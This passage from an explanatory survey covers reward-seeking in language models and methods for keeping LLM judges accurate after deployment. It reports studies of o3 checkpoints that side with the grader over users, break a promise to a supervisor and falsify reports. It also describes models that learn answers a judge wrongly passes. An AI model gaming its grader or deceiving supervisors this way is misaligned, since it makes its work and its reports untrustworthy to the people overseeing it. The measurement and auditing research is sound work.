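Training can lead a model to game its grader (whatever scores its answers) without intending to, but it may also teach the model to think about the grader. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is more like a call handler who considers what an auditor wants to hear.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to score well with its grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards that behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second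 copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

If the first copy uses the grader's supposed favorite style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model given them in its instructions may treat them as a test. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly on three of four tests.

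They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less between versions. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, and weaker and mixed on the other two.

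In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Among models that believed the grader rewards honesty, promise-breaking fell from 24% to 9%, so testing only those models would have made the later version look more honest. The other column shows that its honesty depended much more on what it thought would score well. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

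Højmark and colleagues examined several possible explanations for the change, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found none adequate. But the results come from one training run and from versions without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave.

Some of the models' written reasoning is also consistent with this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, includes an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray note shows that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the note and answers 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

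Learning to reward-hack seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models to do this. On one coding choice, the gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version trained to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

Training on a wider variety of tasks might not prevent all this, because it could remove tricks that work on only one kind of task and leave the more general strategy of seeking reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favors strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward. With 100 kinds of task, a trick specific to one helps on 1% of them, while working out what the grader rewards could help on all 100. *Physics of RL* reaches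 a similar hypothesis from a simple mathematical model.

The evidence that ordinary training makes models more reward-seeking is still limited. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or o3's run may have been unusual. Testing more models at several stages of training would help distinguish these explanations.

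## A customer support model trained on claim-level rewards

The judges in those experiments mostly scored whole answers. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) at the company T-Tech trained a customer support model on scores for the separate factual claims in its answers. The model answers chat questions about a bank's referral program, which pays bonuses to customers who invite friends. The "operators" in the title are the people who used to answer many of these questions.

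### What was wrong with the handlers' replies

Most of the handlers' replies were probably correct, but handlers could see records that the AI agent couldn't. A handler who writes "your bonus will arrive on Friday" may have just looked up the date, but a model trained to imitate that reply learns to promise dates it can't check.

The researchers built Walker, an AI agent based on GPT-5.2, to find such statements. Walker splits a reply into individual factual claims and looks for each one in the support model's knowledge base and in saved customer records. For example, "Your friend has finished every step, and the status will update within 96 hours" contains two claims. Walker has to check the first against the friend's record and the second against a written rule. It labels each claim as supported, partially supported or not found.

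It found full support for 74.8% of 8,680 claims, and only 54.8% of the 2,760 replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unresolved claims depended on missing or incomplete customer records. The rest mostly concerned rules that nobody had written down where the model could read them.

In a test on 100 examples, 66% of the gaps Walker flagged were real, and it found 90% of the real ones. If those rates hold for the full set, about 19% of the claims lacked support, not 25%. The researchers' inspection of examples suggested that handlers had made errors in at most about 5% of them. So "unreliable" here mostly means that the model can't check a claim, not that the claim is false.

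Editors used the unresolved claims to repair the knowledge base. For example, a handler had told a customer about the 96-hour wait, but no document available to the model mentioned it, so an editor added the rule. When no document had the answer, editors asked the team responsible.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 4,270 past conversations. For each one, the model wrote eight answers, and GPT-5.5 scored them on precision and coverage. Precision is how well the evidence the model retrieved supports the claims in its answer. Coverage is how much of the handler's reply the answer conveys, counting only the claims Walker verified. Training made answers more likely if they scored above the average of the eight and less likely if below.

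The judge compares all eight answers at once. OpenPipe's *RULER*, the guide to this method, says that ranking answers is easier for language models than scoring each one alone, and that only the ranking matters in this type of training. T-Tech's reward also depends on the scores themselves, because it combines them with other numbers and caps the result. If the judge gave 0.9 to the best of eight poor answers, the formula would treat that answer as well supported.

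### How the reward changed

The researchers compared versions of the reward on 500 other conversations. In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of text answers that GPT-5.5 flagged for stating an unsupported or distorted fact or breaking a response rule. The last column shows how often the model gave an answer rather than asking a question, handing over to a person or leaving the referral topic.

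| Reward | Hallucination rate | Met the customer's need | Gave a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Both, as a harmonic mean | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Plus credit for reading the rules | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Plus a score for obeying the rules | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| More weight on precision | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
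| Flags in place of the rule score | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| Plus a penalty for long or malformed runs (final) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding coverage alone gives the model no reason to avoid inventing facts, and rewarding precision alone favors short, evasive answers. The harmonic mean, 2pc/(p + c) for precision p and coverage c, was a compromise. The hallucination rate was 39.1% when the coverage target included the handlers' unverified claims. Leaving those claims out lowered the rate but made the model slightly worse at meeting customers' needs.

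Under the harmonic mean, the model nearly stopped consulting its knowledge base and answered from memory, so the researchers added a small bonus for reading the relevant sections. Doubling the bonus raised the hallucination rate again, to 30.7%, perhaps because answers could then reach the maximum reward with weaker support. The next addition covered facts that are true but confidential, such as how much the inviter earns when the customer is the invited friend.

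At that point, GPT-5.5 still flagged 17.2% of answers. One weakness was that the harmonic mean of precision and coverage increases little with precision when coverage is low. With coverage at 0.2, raising precision from 0.5 to 1 adds about 0.05 to the reward. The same change adds 0.22 under the replacement formula, p(0.3 + 0.7c), where p is precision and c is coverage.

The researchers based the flags on support-quality assessors' comments on 674 of the model's answers. They turned the recurring complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks and kept the ten that the model failed in more than 5% of conversations and clearly more often than handlers did. These checks cover errors such as skipping a required lookup, giving a misleading explanation of a delayed bonus and delivering bad news inappropriately. GPT-5.5 assigns most of the flags, and fixed software rules add privacy checks. The researchers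 set each check's weight by hand, between 0.1 and 0.5.

Nobody knows how much each check contributed, because the researchers replaced the rule score with all ten checks at once and added a penalty for missing the customer's need. To separate the effects, they would have to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out one item each time. A company that copied the rubric wouldn't know which checks it could safely drop.

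### One reply through the final formula

For an ordinary text answer, the final reward is:

min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × (0.4 + 0.6(1 − v)) × t

Here q is the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the model read, and v is the total weight of its flags, capped at 1. An answer that partly misses the customer's need has its coverage capped and gets a slightly higher v. The last factor, t, is 1 for a normal run. It halves for each of three faults, such as a single step longer than 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and falls further if the whole run exceeds 5,000 tokens. A 10,000-token run with only short steps would keep a quarter of its reward.

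Suppose a customer asks why a bonus hasn't arrived, and the handler's reply makes five claims: the friend has finished every step, the status will update within 96 hours, the bonus is $20, it will arrive within two weeks of the update, and the payments team knows about the delay. Walker verifies all but the last, so four claims count toward coverage.

The model reads the right section and replies that the friend has finished every step, that the status will update within 96 hours, and that the $20 bonus will arrive by then too. Three of its four claims have support, so p is 0.75. It conveys three of the four verified claims, so c is also 0.75. Suppose the judge adds a flag worth 0.3 for a misleading explanation. With q and t both 1, the calculation is:

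- Claims and reading: 0.75 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75) + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.769
- Flags: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82
- Reward: 0.769 × 0.82 × 1 = 0.63

If the model had not mentioned when the money would arrive, p would be 1 and the first line would come to 1.025, which is capped at 1. The answer would get full marks as long as the judge decided that it met the customer's need. Leaving out a fact therefore scores higher than guessing it, as the researchers intended, but adding the correct payment date would earn nothing more. A fully supported answer that draws on every relevant section needs only about 71% of the verified claims to reach the maximum.

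The penalty for a serious violation is also fairly mild. An otherwise perfect answer that revealed the inviter's bonus would still score 0.7 if it raised a single flag at the highest weight. Training would make that answer more likely if the other seven answers averaged less than 0.7.

### Results on past conversations

The table compares the final model with the alternatives on the same 500 conversations, all of which the bank's old bot had failed to handle alone.

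| Model | Hallucination rate | Met the customer's need | Gave a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5, revising its own draft | 15.8% | 82.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| The same with an optimized prompt | 58.6% | 84.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen trained on the final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

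The hallucination rate counts only text answers, and the final model gave many more of them than the imitator. Both models produced about eight flagged answers per 100 conversations, but the final model produced 81 unflagged ones and the imitator 52. However, the final model failed to meet the customer's need more often than any other model in the table.

The two models also made different mistakes. GPT-5.5 flagged facts from outside the evidence in 6.0% of the imitator's answers and 0.8% of the final model's. Distorted evidence was still common in both, at 10.2% and 8.0%. Confusing a status update with a payment, as in the example above, is a distortion of evidence.

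The researchers also trained a model to imitate the handlers' replies directly, after rewriting those replies to remove unsupported claims. That model met the customer's need only 55.2% of the time, perhaps because the deleted claims often addressed what the customer had asked about.

Choosing among rewards on the same 500 conversations could have made the chosen reward look better than it was. On 500 later conversations, the final model still had a lower hallucination rate than the imitator, at 7.1% compared with 11.2%.

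### Results with customers

T-Tech then randomly assigned 19,118 customers to five systems for nine days. Assessors who didn't know which system had written an answer reviewed 800 conversations for each of the three models T-Tech had trained.

| System | Closed without a person | Change in handler time per customer | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule-based bot | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | Not reported |
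| Imitator | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Trained on a reward for style | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Trained on the final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

Without any of this training, GPT-5.5 closed slightly more conversations than the final model, but T-Tech wanted a model it could run itself, partly to control costs. GPT-5.5's result means that most of the improvement over the old bot can't be credited to the claim-level reward. The best evidence for the reward is the comparison with the imitator, which closed slightly fewer conversations than the final model and made more than three times as many critical errors.

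The style model learned to follow templates based on good handler replies. An LLM judge preferred its answers to the final model's in 74.2% of votes that weren't ties, and the judge agreed reasonably well with people (kappa of 0.63). The style model still closed fewer conversations than the final model. It also hallucinated more, so its style may not be the reason. But the judge's agreement with people didn't ensure that its scores predicted what customers would do.

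In a second, eight-day test with about 17,500 conversations per system, the final model closed 80.8% of conversations without a human agent, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. Assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of the model's conversations that they reviewed. T-Tech, like LATAM, also counted repeat contacts. Within 48 hours, 28.9% of the model's customers came back, compared with 34.1% of the bot's. Within five days, the rates were closer, at 39.8% and 42.7%. Some customers may have waited until the 96 hours had passed before writing again.

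This second test compared whole systems, including new tools and a better knowledge base, so it can't isolate the effect of the training. The model also handles one subject in one language, and it can look things up but can't change an account.

After launch, assessors found errors of any severity in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations, up from 9.3% in the test. Average customer satisfaction was about 4.1, down from 4.4. The mix of customers and questions may have changed, so these differences don't necessarily mean the model got worse.

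### Feedback from Airbnb's support staff

T-Tech learned from finished conversations, whereas *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that collects feedback while staff are helping customers. It suggests two replies, and the staff member records which is better, whether they would use it and why, which of the retrieved documents were relevant, and what information was missing. In the trial, 40 people labeled more than 5,000 cases. Airbnb had needed three months to update its models with labels collected separately, and the new system cut that to weeks.

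| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Before | Trained on separate labels | Trained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Match with the documents people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Staff also adopted 4.5% more of the suggestions. The separate labels had already produced 41% to 70% of each gain in the table, so live collection accounts for only the rest. The test cases also came from the live system, which may favor the model trained on that system's labels.

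Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes about missing information when staff wrote them during the case, and with 63.9% when staff wrote them afterwards. For the other three kinds of feedback, the delay made almost no difference.

### When the staff are wrong

Airbnb's reviewers, helped by a language model, check whether each label fits what the staff member actually did. They look for cases where someone prefers one reply but sends the other, or marks a policy as irrelevant and then relies on it. This check catches careless labels better than mistaken ones, because someone who misunderstands the refund policy can label accordingly and give the customer the wrong advice without being inconsistent. Filtering with a language model removed 34.5% of the examples for training the reply model. It improved citations, but correctness was 0.880 with or without it.

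T-Tech's method protects better against a single handler's mistake, because a false claim counts toward coverage only if the documents or records also appear to support it. It offers less protection against mistakes that handlers share. The researchers kept only the checks that the model failed clearly more often than the handlers did, so the flags don't penalize a bad habit that both have.

Staff also sometimes correct AI suggestions that were acceptable. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes another T-Tech system, in which staff accept or correct the AI's next step. Staff rejected 9,370 suggestions over four days, and the researchers estimate from a sample that 37.2% of these were acceptable. Often the staff member just wanted softer wording or an optional extra check.

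How a company uses such corrections makes a large difference. Adding them as further examples to imitate raised accuracy on the rejected cases from 14.9% to 25.7% and barely affected accuracy on ordinary ones. Training the model to prefer each correction over the rejected suggestion lowered its accuracy on ordinary cases from 76.0% to 70.0% with one method and 68.7% with another. Borovkov and colleagues attribute this drop to the acceptable suggestions among the rejected ones and to the unusual mix of cases that staff correct.

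### When the policy changes

If the bank changes a payment deadline, an editor can update the knowledge base, and T-Tech's model can give the new date without retraining. That works only if the model looks up the rule, which earlier versions had nearly stopped doing. The old training conversations would also need to go through Walker again. Otherwise, the next round of training would reward answers that give the old deadline for coverage and penalize them for precision.

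Airbnb's staff can report a missing rule as soon as they need it, and the system can retrain every week. But Airbnb got better results from mixing old and new labels than from using new ones alone, and old labels can reflect an outdated policy. Borovkov and colleagues' system is more cautious. When quality measures for one type of request fall, it returns those requests to staff and retrains on how staff handle them. Customers may still get wrong answers until those measures fall. None of the three studies reports how its system performed after a particular policy change.

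### When the training judge also grades the result

GPT-5.5 scored T-Tech's model both in training and on the 500 test conversations. That makes the test a weak check, like OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update, so the researchers had three other judges rescore the answers.

| Judge | Final model's hallucination rate | Imitator's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
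| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7% | 5.2% |

All four judges rank the final model first, but their estimates of how often it hallucinates range from one answer in 67 to about one in eleven. Different judges can also share a weakness. The human review is better evidence because the assessors never saw the judges' scores. The assessors found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the imitator's answers and 0.6% of the final model's.

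*Autorubric* (2026) describes a similar check on a model trained and tested with the same Gemini judge. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the trained model's lead over the untrained one shrank to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models wrote new answers for this check, so the change of judge may not fully explain the smaller lead.

Airbnb measured helpfulness with both a model trained on human preferences and GPT-4. Each agreed with the company's experts about 80% of the time. People also compared the replies directly, and they preferred the retrained model's 60% of the time and the old model's 33% of the time.

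Human reviews can go wrong for reasons as mundane as a software fault. When T-Tech compared its hallucination judge with human labels on 1,025 answers, kappa was only 0.38. The labeling software had garbled currency symbols, so people had flagged 139 answers for a fault that wasn't in the originals. After the researchers corrected some of the disputed labels, kappa rose to 0.62. They changed labels only where the judge and the people disagreed, so the corrections could only raise agreement. The review also found 103 real errors the judge had missed.

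## How to keep a learned evaluator accurate after deployment

A company that keeps using a judge after launch has to estimate how often the judge is wrong and notice when that rate changes. Both tasks require human reviewers, who can check only a small share of the conversations the judge scores, so it matters a lot which conversations they check and how the company uses the results.

### Correcting for a judge's known errors

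For a judge that passes or fails conversations, sensitivity is the share of good conversations it passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones it fails. Suppose 80% of an AI agent's conversations are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. Out of 1,000 conversations, it passes 760 of the 800 good ones and 80 of the 200 bad ones, for a pass rate of 84%.

The same reasoning works for any true pass rate:

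observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.44/0.55, which is 80%.

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the company has people score some of the conversations that the judge has scored.

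The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad conversations equally often. A low J magnifies errors in the other numbers. A one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of 1.8 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.55, and four points when J is 0.25.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided that the judge's error rates on each kind stay the same. For example, if only 60% of conversations were good, this judge would report 73%, and the formula would turn that back into 60%. Training an AI agent on the judge's scores can change the judge's error rates.

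### When training changes the error rates

Suppose the company trains its AI agent on the judge's scores. Quality stays at 80%, but the agent learns to give bad answers that the judge scores highly, and the judge's specificity falls to 0.30.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good conversations passed | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Bad conversations passed | 80 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
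| Judge's pass rate | 84% | 90% |
| Pass rate after the old correction | 80% | 91% |
| Pass rate after an updated correction | 80% | 80% |

The old correction is now slightly worse than none. It divides the judge's false six-point rise by 0.55, which turns it into eleven points.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a more extreme case. A language model answered math problems, judged its own answers and then trained on those judgments. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. The judge passed 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. Zhou had kept the model from reasoning step by step, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. When the model could reason, it got most problems right, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of correct answers was only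 about nine percentage points.

An old correction can also mislead a company that is choosing between two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The better model led by 4.8 points. Applying the same correction to both models put the better one 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both confidence intervals excluded a tie. The judges could barely tell the better model's right answers from its wrong ones, but did much better with the other model's answers.

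### How many audits would reveal the change

The company can find out by having people score a random sample of the newly trained agent's conversations. The usual formula for detecting a change in a proportion from a to b is:

n = [(1.96√(a(1 − a)) + 0.84√(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.60 to 0.30, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company needs to audit about 20 bad conversations. Only one conversation in five is bad, so it needs roughly 100 random audits. It needs about 70 to show only that quality isn't 91%.

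These figures apply only if the old specificity of 0.60 is known exactly. If the company had estimated it from a sample, it would need about 42 bad conversations from each period, which would take about 210 random audits before training and 210 after.

Sprinklr's annotators took 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, so 100 audits at that pace would take 40 to 60 hours. Giving a single pass-or-fail verdict should be quicker than scoring Sprinklr's long list of measures. The time is easier to justify after each round of training than every week, because training is when the error rates are most likely to change.

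*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) requires a check of the judge's adjusted scores before a result is reported. The method adjusts the scores to match a small set of trusted labels, then tests the adjustment against a few new labels for each new model or period. If the adjusted scores are too high or too low on average, the company must redo the adjustment or withhold the quality level. In a test on about 5,000 prompts, the adjustment held for three altered versions of a chatbot, and the check caught its failure on a fourth that had been made deliberately unhelpful. The failure on the unhelpful version was easy to catch. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the test doesn't show how well the method tracks human judgment.

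### Why an anchor set would miss it

An anchor set is a fixed set of conversations with settled scores, which the current judge rescores regularly. Suppose the company's anchor set has 200 conversations from before the training, 160 of them good and 40 bad. The judge passes 152 of the good ones and 16 of the bad ones, 84% of the total. After the training, it gives the same result, because the judge hasn't changed and the anchor set contains none of the new bad answers that it wrongly passes.

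Li relies on this limitation. Changes in the product can't affect the old conversations, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. A company can therefore use an anchor set to find out whether a falling average comes from the judge or from the AI agent, but not whether the judge is still accurate on what the agent says now. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for this second problem, where a fixed judge's scores agree less with people's because the conversations have changed. It treats rewriting the judge's prompt as maintenance that never ends.

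An anchor set has to be fairly large even for its proper purpose. Li's switch to another Gemini model was hard to detect because it moved average scores only slightly. A set of 50 anchors, rescored once every 20 conversations, revealed the switch in 4 of 60 runs. A set of 200, rescored four times as often, revealed it in all 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 on a second dataset.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run monthly, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li found that repeating a standard test after every rescored anchor raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

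Li's alternative works like a gambler who starts with $1 and uses each anchor to bet that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. The company can check the gambler's total after every anchor and raise the alarm only when it reaches $10. Li's version uses a higher threshold because it tracks several measures at once, and it raised false alarms in 3% of runs.

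Anchors also go out of date, and Li notes that the company has to refresh the set when the standard changes. New audits are a good source of replacements. Adding some of the bad answers that the judge missed would show whether a revised judge catches them, though it wouldn't have warned the company in time.

### Combining a few audits with many scores

Once a company has fresh audits, it could ignore the judge and report the auditors' pass rate. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, usually gives a more precise answer by using both:

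estimate = judge's rate on all conversations − (judge's rate on the audited ones − auditors' rate on the same ones)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 conversations. Auditors score a random 200 of them and pass 163, or 81.5%, while the judge passed 184 of the same 200, or 92%. The judge's pass rate was 10.5 points too high on the sample, so the estimated pass rate for all 10,000 is 90 − 10.5, or 79.5%. The auditors' 81.5% was a little high because the sample happened to contain more good conversations than usual, as the judge's scores partly show: it passed 92% of the sample but only 90% overall.

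The method needs no assumption about how the judge goes wrong, but it needs audits of the current AI agent. A refined version multiplies the judge's two rates by a weight, which can be small if the judge is poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. Most versions assume the company chose the audits at random or by some other fixed rule, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

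Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error correction. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, that their formulas give for the worked example with 200 fresh audits and enough scored conversations to make the sampling error from those conversations negligible.

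| Method | Specificity 0.60 | Specificity 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors alone | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Error correction | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| The same with the best weight | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The error correction does worse here than ignoring the judge, even before training. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be for the correction to do better. The threshold is about 89% if the judge is equally accurate on good and bad conversations and 80% of conversations are good. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough at any pass rate, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

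Prediction-powered inference also saves fewer audits when the judge gets worse. With the best weight, the company needs about 128 audits before the training and about 178 afterwards to match the precision of 200 audits without the judge.

Saying which method the company used matters more than the choice of method. Fiedler asks for reports to state whether anyone corrected the judge's scores, where the labels for the correction came from, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals. When sensitivity and specificity are poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a formula that gives a more favorable result. On the biology questions, prediction-powered inference correctly identified the better model but put its lead at about 14 points, roughly three times the true figure.

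### Random audits and targeted ones

A company can also use the judge's scores to decide which conversations to audit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends sorting all conversations into about ten bands by score, auditing the same proportion of each band at random, and weighting each band's human average by the band's size. In tests on three sets of human preference labels and one set of labels for whether sources supported the answers, adding the best simple statistical correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

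In the worked example, the judge gives only a pass or a fail, so there are two bands. Splitting 200 audits between passes and fails in proportion to their numbers gives a standard error of 2.7 points after training, the same as prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Combining the two methods adds little because they use the same information from the judge.

Liu and colleagues found that spending more of the budget on conversations where the judge seems unsure sometimes helped a lot. It could also increase the error, because people's verdicts varied within bands that the judge had scored confidently. An increase is more likely when an AI agent is trained on the judge's scores, because the agent learns to produce bad answers that score well, and those fall in the bands that such a plan would audit least.

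Targeted audits, such as those guided by IBM's ranking of calls for review, are better for finding bad conversations to fix than for estimating how many there are. After the training in the example, the judge fails 100 conversations, 60 of which are bad, so auditors who check only those 100 will find many bad conversations. But like appeals, these audits miss the 140 bad conversations that the judge passes.

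If a company wants one sample for both purposes, it can audit a larger share of the fails than of the passes, as long as it records each conversation's chance of selection. An auditor who checks half of the fails and a tenth of the passes would count each audited fail as two conversations and each audited pass as ten.

The conversations used to measure a judge also need to be separate from those used to improve it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt on 15 folders of software until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 folders, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time.

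### When the auditors are wrong

All these methods bring the judge's figure closer to the auditors' verdicts, which may also be wrong. If the auditors missed three in five bad conversations, as the IRS's reviewers seem to have done, roughly, on tax law calls, they would pass 92% of the conversations in the example. Prediction-powered inference would then also give an estimate of 92%, with a narrow confidence interval that doesn't account for the auditors' errors.

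Double scoring, in which two auditors score the same conversations without seeing each other's answers, gives a rough estimate of how many bad conversations they miss. Suppose each auditor marks 30 of 200 conversations as bad, and they agree on 24. Each has caught 24 of the other's 30, or 80%. If neither marks good conversations as bad and their misses are unrelated, the sample contains about 30/0.8, or 37 to 38, bad conversations, of which the auditors together found 36. If they tend to overlook the same problems, the real number is higher than this estimate, so some samples should include conversations with confirmed answers.

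The company doesn't need to double-score every conversation. *Autorubric* reports relabeling 50 of its 100 chatbot conversations, and the two rounds of labels agreed with an average kappa of 0.69. If agreement is much lower on one question than on the others, that question probably needs rewriting before anyone blames the judge for getting it wrong.

Some conclusions also hold when the labels are fairly noisy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of different LLM judges. Flipping 10% of the reference labels at random raised it only to 0.226. However, a mistake that all the auditors make in the same direction would distort the results more than random flips do.

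### A second judge kept out of training

Human audits are too slow to use throughout training, which may require thousands of judgments at every step. A second judge whose scores are never used to train the model provides a warning with less effort.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots on scores from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the chatbot's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per word, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training answer. On medical questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the Sonnet score fell about 22 points from its peak.

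The researchers look at whether the two scores move apart, not at the size of the gap. If a second judge always scores ten points too low, its scores still rise and fall with quality, so a constant bias can't make one score fall while the other rises. A bias that changes as the chatbot changes could have that effect. The researchers also looked at the chatbot's answers, which had become more like templates.

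They also tried to slow the gaming by hiding a random third to half of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so no single criterion was a steady target. For the largest chatbot, this raised the second judge's scores late in training by up to seven points on science questions and about two on medical ones, but the science score still fell at least 16 points from its peak.

The main weakness of a second judge is that it may miss the same errors as the first. In Zhou's experiment, the model trained only on its own verdicts, but other judges also became more likely to pass its wrong answers. A Llama judge's pass rate for these answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's rose from 76% to 92%. Even a panel that required judges from all three model families to accept an answer passed 55% of the wrong ones. With the error correlation of 0.206 from the study of judge consensus, ten judges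 provide only about as much information as three and a half independent ones.

Zhou got much better results by requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the model's. The judge then passed about 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou told it to recompute the answer while checking. Math problems have a single right answer, so the effect may be smaller in customer service. But a company could have its judge look up the refund policy and write down what the customer is owed before it considers what the AI agent said.

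### Checking against what happened next

Later events, such as repeat contacts, provide evidence that doesn't come from another reader of the transcript. For an AI agent that changes orders, another example is how often staff have to correct an order afterwards.

Suppose staff later correct 5% of the orders from good conversations and 40% of those from bad ones. If 80% of conversations are good, they correct 12% of all orders. If the share of good conversations had really risen to 91%, they would correct about 8%. If the judge's score climbs while the correction rate stays at 12%, the company has reason to order fresh audits immediately. The company can track corrections on every order at little extra cost, so it can distinguish even a small change from chance.

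*AutoRefine* (2026) goes further and uses outcomes to calibrate judges of computer code. It treats what happens to the code in the developers' workflow as a noisy label, since whether developers accept code depends on many things besides its quality. A second model explains each label or withholds it. The study leaves an independent audit of a representative sample for later. Customer service outcomes are also noisy, because staff may correct an order when the customer changes their mind. If the company starts rewarding the AI agent for fewer corrections, it will also need a new outside check, since the agent could reduce corrections by making problems harder to report.

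### Replacing the judge without losing the history

A judge that misses too much eventually needs a new prompt or a new model, and each change makes its scores harder to compare with earlier ones. A company can limit the damage by running the old and new judges side by side on the same conversations before it switches. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls on conversations of known quality, with a different response to each kind of change:

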